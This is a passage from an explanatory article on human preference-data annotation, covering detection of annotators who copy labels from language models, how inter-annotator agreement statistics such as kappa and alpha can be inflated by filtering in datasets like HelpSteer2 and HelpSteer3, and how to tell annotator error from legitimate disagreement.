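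This doesn't contradict the studies of pasted text, because a person who pastes in a model's answer is not an agent. Gordon and colleagues also found signs of people using models for written or difficult questions. The low figure calls for some caution because, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, which outside researchers cannot inspect. The detector made no mistakes on 249 test surveys, but these included only five kinds of agent. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. On the seven platforms it tested, 6% to 41% of participants failed AI-detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

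Detection methods designed for people may also miss agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt their survey. Gemini's agent refused every time, and Claude's refused whenever the survey asked for answers without AI. When Claude's agent did take part, it entered text without pasting, so a check for pasted text would have missed it.

### Why these rates may not apply to preference labels

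Annotators are more tempted to use a model when comparing two long technical answers, which can take many minutes, than when choosing between two short responses. The short comparison takes a few seconds, so a model saves little time. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the published version of the 2023 follow-up, predicts that model use will spread to multiple-choice tasks as models improve and become easier to build into people's work.

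The 2025 studies suggest that people who paste in written answers do not always use a model for the rest of the task. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of flagged participants answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. The leading models all answered it correctly, so some flagged participants had probably clicked an answer without reading. Written justifications, like those required for HelpSteer3-Preference, are therefore only indirect evidence of how annotators chose their labels. An annotator who used a model to write the justification may have copied the label too, chosen it carelessly or chosen it sincerely.

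A preference label alone does not show whether the annotator used a language model. A written answer's vocabulary and style can be compared with a model's, but an "A" copied from a model is identical to an "A" chosen after careful thought. A developer could count how often an annotator's choices match a model's over hundreds of pairs, but an honest annotator with similar taste would also match it often.

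### Scoring what the model cannot explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score for this problem. It is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that judge annotators by how their answers relate to other people's when no answer is known to be correct. Ordinary peer prediction can reward copiers for agreeing with one another, so the new score counts only the agreement that a model's labels do not explain. For a choice between A and B, it works as follows:

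1. The developer has a language model label the pairs, preferably the model that annotators are most likely to copy.
2. The developer sorts the pairs into two groups, those where the model chose A and those where it chose B.
3. For each pair an annotator labelled, the developer picks another annotator of that pair at random. If the two agree, the first annotator gains a point.
4. The developer then picks a different pair from the same group that the second annotator also labelled. If the second annotator's answer there matches the first annotator's answer on the original pair, the first annotator loses a point.
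5. The developer averages the points within each group, then combines the two averages in proportion to the size of the groups.

The fourth step removes the agreement that would occur even if both annotators ignored the responses and tended to side with the model. Any remaining agreement must come from something specific to the pair of responses that the model's label does not capture.

Pure copying scores about zero because a copier gives the same answer throughout a group. Suppose the model chose A for every pair in a group, and honest annotators choose A on 70% of those pairs. A copier always answers A and therefore matches an honest annotator 70% of the time, whether their answers are for the same pair or different pairs. Two copiers always match, so in both cases the points gained and lost cancel out.

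### How copying raises agreement

Suppose that 30% of annotators copy their labels from one model, and that the developer gets identical labels from that model. Honest annotators agree with each other on 70% of pairs, and with the model on 70%, whether the model chose A or B. When two honest annotators label different pairs that have the same model label, their labels match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

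| Two randomly chosen annotators | How often this occurs | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 49% | 70% | 58% | 0.12 |
| One honest, one copier | 42% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Both copiers | 9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All combinations | 100% | 72.7% | 66.8% | 0.06 |

Copying has raised overall agreement from 70% to 72.7%, although 30% of the labels no longer contain any human judgement. A developer who looked only at agreement would think the data had improved, but the average score has halved from 0.12 to 0.06. With three annotators per pair, at least two are copiers on about 22% of pairs, so the model's label wins the majority vote regardless of the third annotator's opinion.

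Identifying individual copiers is harder. In this example, copiers score zero on average and honest annotators score 0.084, a figure lowered because they are sometimes compared with copiers. If each annotator labels 180 pairs and the developer makes one comparison per pair, the standard error of a score is about 0.04, so some honest annotators will score lower than some copiers.

### Cleverer cheating and other limits

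To withstand every kind of cheating, the method needs the strong assumption that the labels cheaters get from their models give almost no information about the right answer, or about what other cheaters' models chose, beyond what the developer's own model labels provide. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this with five models and found that it generally fails, even when the developer and the cheaters use the same model, because separate runs still have more in common than the developer's labels account for.

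Annotators could exploit this by combining their own judgement with a model's, for example by answering A whenever either favours A. The researchers prove that such a strategy earns a higher score than honest work in some circumstances. But annotators would still have to judge every pair themselves, so it would not appeal to those who want to save effort.

A weaker assumption is enough for annotators who copy a model's labels or guess on some or all pairs. After allowing for the labels the developer generates with a model, honest annotators' answers must be more closely related to each other than to copied answers, and more closely related than copied answers are to each other. This generally held when the developer used the same model as the copiers. A developer who does not know which model the copiers use can calculate scores with several models and keep each annotator's lowest score.

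The researchers tested the score on MultiPref by replacing some annotators with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. When GPT-4 also supplied the developer's labels, a real annotator outscored a cheater about 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for a similar score that did not account for the model and 65% for plain agreement. The test assumes all the original annotators were honest, which may be wrong, and it does not measure how common copying is.

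An honest annotator with unusual preferences can also score near zero, because few other people share the judgements on which that annotator disagrees with the model. A low score is therefore a reason to review someone's work, but not enough to withhold their pay.

### Suggestions from a model

Some developers openly show annotators a model's suggested label to speed up the work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice with 410 people recruited on Prolific. Participants assigned themes to quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines in New York. Five people judged each quote. Some participants saw GPT-4's suggestions and others saw none.

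When annotators did not see GPT-4's labels, a majority chose only 40% of them. When the form suggested those labels, a majority chose 81–87%, depending on how it displayed them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this shift. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so the suggestions also made annotators look more reliable. The suggestions did not save time, although annotators who saw them had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

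The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. For the same GPT-4 labels, the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against annotators who had seen the suggestions.

Some of the change may have been an improvement, because a suggestion can draw attention to a theme the annotator overlooked. The effect may also be smaller for preference labels, where annotators choose between two responses instead of searching a long list of themes. But a developer who wants independent human preferences should hide the model's choice until the annotator has recorded their own. If the project needs suggestions, the developer should withhold them for a random share of pairs to measure how far the suggestions shift the labels.

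## Measuring agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different annotators give the same item the same label. Copied labels and suggestions from a model can make annotators look more reliable than they are. How the developer measures agreement, and which labels it leaves out beforehand, can also change the result more than the annotators' work does. An agreement figure is therefore only informative if readers know how the developer arrived at it.

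### The main statistics

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. If more than two people label an item, the developer averages the agreement across all pairs. This figure is easy to understand but hard to compare between projects, because some agreement occurs by chance. Two people guessing at random agree on half of all binary choices, but on only a fifth of ratings on a five-point scale.

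Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. p_e is the product of the two annotators' shares for each option, summed over all options. If one annotator chooses A 60% of the time and the other 70%, p_e is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

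On a graded scale, ordinary kappa counts a one-point difference as heavily as a difference between the two extremes. Quadratic weighted kappa uses squared distances instead:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared distance between labels) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

A gap of four points therefore counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

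D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For categories, disagreement is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For graded scales, it is usually the squared distance between them. Alpha needs at least two labels per item, but the same people don't have to label every item.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, compares their uses:

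| Statistic | Annotators | Copes with missing labels | Suits graded scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | No |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Two | No | Yes |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, with the same number of labels per item | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |

Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even when two annotators sort every item into categories, a case in which James describes them as equivalent. Suppose one annotator chooses A on 80 of 100 pairs, the other chooses A on 50, and they agree on 70. Kappa is 0.40 and alpha is 0.34. Alpha is lower because it counts the difference in how often the annotators choose A as disagreement, while kappa adjusts for each annotator's own rate.

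### One level of raw agreement, two values of kappa

Now suppose two annotators with the same habits agree on 70 of 100 pairs:

| How often each chooses A | Both choose A | Both choose B | They disagree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 35 | 35 | 30 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 80 times | 65 | 5 | 30 | 68% | 0.06 |

In the second case, two people who each chose A 80% of the time without reading anything would agree on 68 pairs, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. These annotators agree on only two more. Their weak agreement is clearest when one annotator chooses B, because the other also chooses B on only 5 of those 20 pairs, and chance would give 4.

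The way a developer records the labels can have the same effect. Suppose each pair contains one response from a newer model and one from an older model, in random order. Each annotator prefers the newer model's response 80% of the time, and two annotators agree on 70% of pairs. If the developer records choices as "first" or "second", each option gets about half the labels and kappa is 0.40. If the developer records the same choices as "newer" or "older", kappa is 0.06, because agreement due to the annotators' shared preference for the newer model now counts as chance agreement. Kappa then measures only whether they agree about the exceptions. Both calculations are legitimate, but a developer should state which one it used.

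When the order of the responses is random and annotators can only choose the first or second, kappa is roughly (2 × raw agreement) − 1. However, the two positions aren't always chosen equally often. Jha found that labels in MultiPref favour the second response by 1.78 to 1. At that ratio, ignoring ties, 70% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.35 instead of 0.40.

### Why fixed thresholds mislead

Many researchers still judge kappa against fixed thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. Such thresholds date back to a 1977 scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch based on their own judgement.

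One problem is that kappa depends on the number of options. Suppose two annotators each identify the right label 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other options. Kappa is 0.49, below the threshold, if there are two equally common options and 0.66 if there are five, even though the annotators are equally accurate in both cases.

The choice of statistic also affects how reliable the labels appear. In the example where each annotator chooses A 80 times, kappa is 0.06, but Gwet's AC1, which was designed to be more stable when one label is much more common, is 0.56. A developer could therefore describe the same labels as almost random or moderately reliable.

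Agreement also depends on which pairs the developer selects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on preference training, reports that its researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a person's summary and a model's. These rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.3 and 0.6. A developer could therefore raise kappa just by pairing strong models with weak ones. The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, so annotators need to work independently for their agreement to be meaningful.

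### How agreement rose in HelpSteer2

Few developers report agreement at more than one stage of a project, but Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report it at three in *HelpSteer2*. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators in the United States. The researchers removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because they did not expect these annotators to judge them competently.

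Annotators rated both responses to a prompt, one after the other, on five qualities, each scored from 0 to 4. Each response had at least three annotators. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Quadratic weighted kappa rose for every quality:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
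| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping contested items | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements included several different changes:

- The researchers and Scale AI clarified the guidelines, for instance on how to rate helpfulness when the request was unclear.
- At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others.
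- When a response had more than three ratings, the researchers kept only the three that agreed most.

Clearer guidelines can make annotators more consistent. Removing people who often disagree may eliminate careless work, but it also removes careful people with unusual views. Keeping only the three closest ratings raises agreement regardless of their quality. The figure of 0.706 reflects all of these changes, so it doesn't measure how much the labels themselves improved.

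For the last row, the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. In total, they and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations. The final dataset has 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts.

The numerical rules probably account for less than half of these exclusions. Responses had an average of 3.41 ratings, so keeping three per response removes about 12% of the ratings, and dropping 10% of the samples brings the total to about 21%. Most of the other exclusions presumably came from the reviews and the removal of annotators, which depend more on the vendor's judgement.

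The researchers also add annotators only when the first three disagree strongly. Two more people then rate the response, and the researchers discard the ratings furthest from the others. When the first three happen to agree, nobody checks whether two more would have disagreed.

The different qualities can't share a kappa threshold. The final kappa for coherence was barely half that for helpfulness, but most responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. When nearly every score is high, chance agreement is high too, and small differences lower kappa sharply. The published spread of the scores implies that annotators' scores were no further apart on coherence than on helpfulness.

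Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa over alpha because few of their 1,000 annotators had rated the same items. Alpha would also have worked, since it treats annotators as interchangeable and allows for missing labels. If a developer pairs annotators at random, weighted kappa and alpha with squared distances give almost the same result, so the choice probably made little difference.

### The unfiltered labels

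The original release contained only combined scores, so outsiders could not recalculate agreement. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations, including those for samples the researchers had dropped. They converted the scores into preferences by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. On 24% of pairs, annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference.

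The 0.389 is not strictly comparable with the earlier figures, because it measures agreement on the difference between two scores. Subtraction cancels out an annotator's general strictness, which should raise agreement. But two responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so there is less real difference to agree about, and the errors in both scores remain. The fall from 0.791 to 0.389 therefore can't be attributed entirely to filtering.

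A closer comparison is HelpSteer2-Preference, whose annotators compared the responses directly and where filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

### How selection creates agreement

Suppose five annotators choose between A and B by tossing coins. At least three of their labels will always match, so a developer who keeps the three most similar labels for each pair will find perfect agreement. Kappa rises from about 0 to 1, even though the labels are random. Without this selection, three annotators tossing coins would all agree on only a quarter of the pairs.

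Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference and describe it as strong reliability. Their filter keeps a pair if its three closest labels span no more than two points. But among any five labels, at least three must favour the same response, and because each side of the scale has only three grades, those three can't be more than two points apart. The filter therefore never removes a pair with five labels, however much the annotators disagree.

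If five annotators choose among the six grades at random, keeping the three closest labels produces a weighted kappa of about 0.89, almost exactly the reported value. Kappa is about 0.83 if the calculation treats −1 and +1 as neighbouring grades instead of two points apart. With only three random labels per pair, the rule drops 72% of the pairs, and the rest have a kappa of about 0.83.

HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 is not evidence that its annotators were reliable, because its procedure, which includes filtering, can produce about the same figure from random labels. The annotators were almost certainly not guessing, though. HelpSteer2-Preference used nearly the same procedure and had a kappa of 0.489 before filtering, whereas random labels would have had a kappa of about 0.

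Differences in kappa between HelpSteer3's subsets are also hard to interpret. Kappa was 0.857 on Multilingual and 0.896 on General, but the Multilingual labels lie closer to the middle of the scale. With this taken into account, the published figures imply that annotators rating the same pair typically differed by just under one point on both subsets.

Weighted kappa can also hide disagreement about which response is better. Suppose two annotators give the same extreme label on 60 of 100 pairs, half of them −3 and half +3. On the other 40, one chooses −1 and the other +1, with each annotator choosing −1 half the time. They disagree about the winner on 40% of pairs, so kappa for the winner alone is 0.20. Yet weighted kappa is 0.86, because a two-point gap is small compared with the full width of the scale. Developers who train only on "chosen" and "rejected" should therefore report agreement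 on the winner as well.

Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, had five counsellors and four AI systems rate 253 subject lines for counselling emails as good, fair or poor. Alpha was below 0.667, a common minimum. Keeping only the subject lines on which at least six of the nine assessors agreed raised alpha to 0.70 but removed 45.8% of the items. Random ratings filtered the same way would reach an alpha of about 0.23, so selection alone does not explain the result. The filter removed 57% of "fair" ratings, compared with 42% of "good" and 37% of "poor". Middling items were the hardest to agree on, so they make up a smaller share of the filtered set than an assessor would meet in practice.

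*Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) calculates alpha on every text, including the difficult ones. Alpha exceeds 0.8 for six of the eight indicators, which shows that agreement can be high without filtering out difficult texts when a task is well defined. The paper also warns that filtering distorts how often each label occurs.

### Agreement across preference datasets

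Early papers mostly reported raw agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT annotators who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Another group from the same vendors, who took no test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group may have judged easier comparisons, but these figures are not evidence that screening raised agreement.

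*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 63% agreement between annotators and Anthropic researchers. This figure is based on only about 320 examples, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 68%. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unusually poor, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

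*Safe RLHF* (2023) shows how much agreement can depend on the question annotators are asked. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. Separate questions spare annotators from weighing helpfulness against safety, but the developer then has to make that trade-off during training.

In the table below, the kappas marked ≈ are conversions from raw agreement that assume a binary choice with both options equally common:

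| Dataset | Labels compared | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Annotators' choices | 72%, κ ≈ 0.44 | – |
| InstructGPT, screened annotators | Annotators' choices | 72.6%, κ ≈ 0.45 | – |
| InstructGPT, unscreened annotators | Annotators' choices | 77.3%, κ ≈ 0.55 | – |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators' and researchers' choices | – | 63%, κ ≈ 0.26 (weakest preferences removed) |
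| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | Annotators' choices | 69.0%, κ ≈ 0.38 | – |
| Safe RLHF, safety | Annotators' choices | 66.5%, κ ≈ 0.33 | – |
| Safe RLHF, overall preference | Annotators' choices | 61.7%, κ ≈ 0.23 | – |
| MultiPref | Graded preferences, with ties | κ_w = 0.268 | – |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | Scores for single responses | κ_w = 0.465 | κ_w = 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2, converted to preferences | Differences between scores | κ_w = 0.389 | – |
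| HelpSteer2-Preference | Graded preferences | κ_w = 0.489 | κ_w = 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Graded preferences | – | κ_w = 0.890 |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the datasets, because the datasets differ in prompts, questions and statistics. MultiPref, for instance, uses both expert and general annotators, who can record ties. But every figure calculated before filtering is between about 0.2 and 0.55, and only heavily filtered data exceeds 0.75. The much higher kappas of the later datasets are therefore poor evidence that annotators now agree more about which response is better.

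### What to report

A developer should report agreement on all independently collected labels before and after filtering, along with the share of labels and pairs removed at each step. It should separately report agreement on pilot labels collected under older guidelines. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether agreement rose because the instructions became clearer or because the developer discarded labels.

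Each figure also needs a confidence interval. James notes that a significance test shows only whether agreement is better than chance, while an interval shows how precise the estimate is. For two annotators who agree on 70 of 100 pairs and choose A half the time, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.22 to 0.58. Narrowing it to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would take about 1,300 pairs. A common way to calculate an interval is to resample the pairs with replacement, up to the original sample size, and recalculate the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All the labels on a pair must stay together when it is resampled. If a few people did most of the work, the developer should resample annotators too, because the result may depend on those particular people.

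If a project will average several scores, the developer can estimate the reliability of the average without discarding any:

reliability of the average = kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ)

Here k is the number of annotators per item and κ is the agreement between single annotators, measured with weighted kappa or alpha. With HelpSteer2's initial agreement of 0.465 and three annotators, the result is about 0.72. The calculation assumes that annotators' errors are independent, so shared mistakes would make the average rating look more reliable than it is.

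Finally, the developer should break agreement down by type of prompt, and by confidence if annotators record it. *PADMÉ* (2026), a paper on testing automated judges of AI agents, had three annotators label 150 pairs and state how sure they were. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the rest, a difference that a single alpha for all 150 pairs would hide.

An invented project with 2,000 pairs and three labels on each could report its results like this:

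| Labels included | Pairs | Alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 2,000 | 0.46 (0.43–0.49) |
| After dropping 12% of pairs for disagreement | 1,760 | 0.57 (0.54–0.60) |
| Factual questions, all labels | 800 | 0.60 (0.56–0.64) |
| Code, all labels | 600 | 0.54 (0.49–0.59) |
| Creative writing, all labels | 600 | 0.20 (0.15–0.25) |

Someone who saw only the 0.57 would not know that annotators barely agreed about creative writing, or that the project had dropped 240 pairs to reach that figure.

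## Telling error from legitimate disagreement

Low agreement on creative writing could mean that annotators were careless, or that they read carefully and liked different things. Disagreement is legitimate when careful annotators choose differently because of their tastes, their values or how they read an unclear task. A developer who "corrects" this disagreement by majority vote removes the minority's views without fixing any error. One round of labels is not enough to tell error from legitimate disagreement, however many annotators take part.

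### Two explanations for 73% agreement

Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, about the rate OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. Let p be the probability that a label favours the more popular response. Two annotators agree if both choose that response or both choose the other one:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the probability p that an annotator picks the more popular response is about 0.84, since 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. The other 16% of labels could be errors or legitimate disagreement. Perhaps every pair has a better response, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 16% of the time. Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair a different 16% of people prefer the less popular response. Adding annotators to each pair doesn't help distinguish these cases, because panels of five would produce 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 splits at the same rates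 in both.

Asking the same annotators again helps distinguish random error from differences in taste. Annotators always match their own earlier answers if the cause is taste, but only 73% of the time if it is random error, because then a second answer is as independent of the first as another person's would be.

Real data will contain both. Let e be the chance of a slip on any label and q the share of people who prefer the less popular response. Then:

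2 × self-consistency − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e)² × (1 − 2q)²

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, and an annotator who labels a pair twice gives the same answer 90% of the time, then about 5% of labels are slips that contradict the annotator's own preference, and about 12% of annotators hold the minority preference on any given pair. Eliminating every slip would raise agreement only to about 79%. The calculation assumes that both rates are the same for all pairs and that annotators don't remember their first answers.

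A consistent answer can still be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) gives the example of an annotator without medical knowledge who twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. The paper separates an annotator's stable reading of an item, which may be legitimate, from three sources of error: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and temporary lapses, such as those due to fatigue. Having the annotator label the same item again reveals the lapses, but to tell the other three apart, a developer has to check the facts or find out what the annotator was thinking.

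### Why annotators disagreed in two preference datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., ICML 2025) investigates why annotators disagreed in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. It classes a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

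The researchers developed a list of ten causes, in four classes, from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of them then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
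| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Nearly all the percentages are even numbers, which suggests that they come from the 50-pair samples. If so, the 95% intervals for errors run from about 7% to 26% in MultiPref and from 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2. Even at the top of these ranges, errors would be a factor in only a minority of cases, so the small samples are not the main problem with the conclusion.

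A more serious problem is that the list has no category for annotator mistakes, such as misreading the prompt or clicking the wrong button. Its "errors" are faults in the responses. When an annotator makes a mistake, the two responses will usually still differ in length or format, and a researcher looking for a cause of the disagreement could choose that difference. The high rate of disagreement doesn't rule out carelessness either. If each annotator made independent mistakes on 12% of pairs, and ties were impossible, panels of four would split on about 40% of them.

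The causes also overlap. Each column adds up to about 160%, so pairs have more than one cause on average, and the figures do not show which cause decided an annotator's choice. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

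The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that most contested pairs contain something careful people could reasonably disagree about. Only the annotators could say whether they disagreed for that reason.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Annotators could choose several labels but had to give a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

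One text stated that the price of a newspaper insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and one annotator labeled it as contradicting the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. The annotator later rejected their own reasoning, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. The label therefore counted as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning.

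Annotators rejected 11% of their own reasons, and 15% of the distinct labels turned out to be errors. Removing them reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it:

| Labels kept | Distinct labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose authors still accepted their reasons | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those whose reasons at least two colleagues accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The items came from a collection that people had already disagreed about, so 1.50 labels per item is not typical of ordinary text. Selection partly explains the rise in alpha, especially in the last row. Some annotators may also have changed their minds after reading a persuasive explanation rather than after noticing a mistake.

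The results also show that an unpopular label is often valid. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them in an earlier study, and only 35 of the top 100 labels were errors. The top 100 contained 47 errors when the ranking instead counted how many of the other annotators' judgements accepted the reasons for a label, and 46 when GPT-4, a model now long out of date, assessed the reasons. A developer who removes the rarest labels could therefore discard more valid labels than errors.

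Chew and colleagues reanalysed the dataset and found that the apparent source of error depends on what counts as an error. When they counted any departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale. When they counted only labels that annotators had given for reasons they later rejected, the standard deviations were 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. However, four annotators are too few to estimate differences between people precisely.

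The method needs some care with preference pairs, because annotators will rarely reject a reason based on taste. "I chose A because it was shorter", for example, always makes sense as a reason for choosing A. Annotators are more likely to reject a reason that depends on a misreading or a false claim. Projects that already collect written justifications, as HelpSteer3-Preference does, would need to add only the second round.

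### Comparing the crowd with an outside expert

Another possible test is to ask an expert about the contested items. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers judged whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An outside expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' labels. The expert agreed with 78 of the 81 unanimous labels (96.3%), but with only 28 of the 39 majority labels (71.8%) on comments that had divided the workers.

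Unanimity was therefore a good sign that another careful person, answering the same questions, would give the same label. On the split comments, the expert disagreed with the majority 28% of the time, but may have been correcting mistakes or simply adding another opinion. With 73% agreement between annotators, whether they differ because of error or taste, one more ordinary annotator would match a two-to-one majority 73% of the time. The expert's 71.8% is almost the same, although with only 39 comments the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 83%. The comments required a yes-or-no judgement about hostility, so these percentages may not apply to preference pairs.

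The workers' labels also suggest why they disagreed. One worker marked 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, while the others marked 18–33%. On comments promoting the AfD, a far-right party, all six workers' rates were between 2% and 8%. A careless worker would probably stand out on every topic, so this one more likely had a different view of what counts as hostile in economic arguments. This is only suggestive, because the workers mostly labelled different comments.

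Some disagreement also came from the question. In a pilot that asked only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, ten workers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. In the next pilot, new workers reached an alpha of 0.49. The new questions may not explain all of the improvement, since the researchers had also removed one worker for low agreement with the others.

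### When both responses are acceptable

An annotator may also consider both responses good enough. Annotators who are forced to choose can then disagree even though nobody has made a mistake or holds a strong preference. The same annotator may choose differently when shown the pair again, which would look like error. Ghafouri and colleagues' four response types include a similar case, in which the person has no real preference.

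*Hidden Consensus*, a study of 20 Malaysians by Chua and colleagues, avoids the forced choice because participants could accept all three responses to a prompt or none. The researchers compared the responses that a majority accepted with the single response that ordinary aggregation would keep.

On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing one winner would discard another that most people found acceptable. On 41% of prompts, there was no unique winner. The response in third position won on only 14 of the 107 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73, so recording only the winners would make it look much worse than people thought it was.

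However, random acceptance would produce almost the same 79%. On a stricter measure, all three participants accepted at least two responses on 21.5% of prompts, only slightly above the roughly 18% expected by chance. The instructions may also have encouraged acceptance by telling participants that there was no single correct answer. Even so, the study shows why developers should ask about acceptability separately, since a preference label cannot distinguish a bad response from a good one that narrowly lost.

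### What to do with a contested pair

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend using small pilots to find out whether disagreement comes from the design of the task, ambiguous guidelines or personal judgement. They distinguish tasks with observable answers, such as counting words, from those that depend on people's beliefs and experience. One preference pair can involve both, for example if a user asks for a funny poem of exactly 20 words. The following checks start with the causes that a developer can establish without asking the annotators again:

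1. **Check the prompt.** Look for more than one reasonable reading. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server, and the other imitated its command line. If the project needs a single reading, clarify the prompt and collect new labels. If real users write such prompts, keep the pair and record the ambiguity.
2. **Check the guideline.** If it settles the question, ask the annotators who misapplied it to label the pair again. If it doesn't, decide whether it should. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose researchers focused so much on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a violent crime series.
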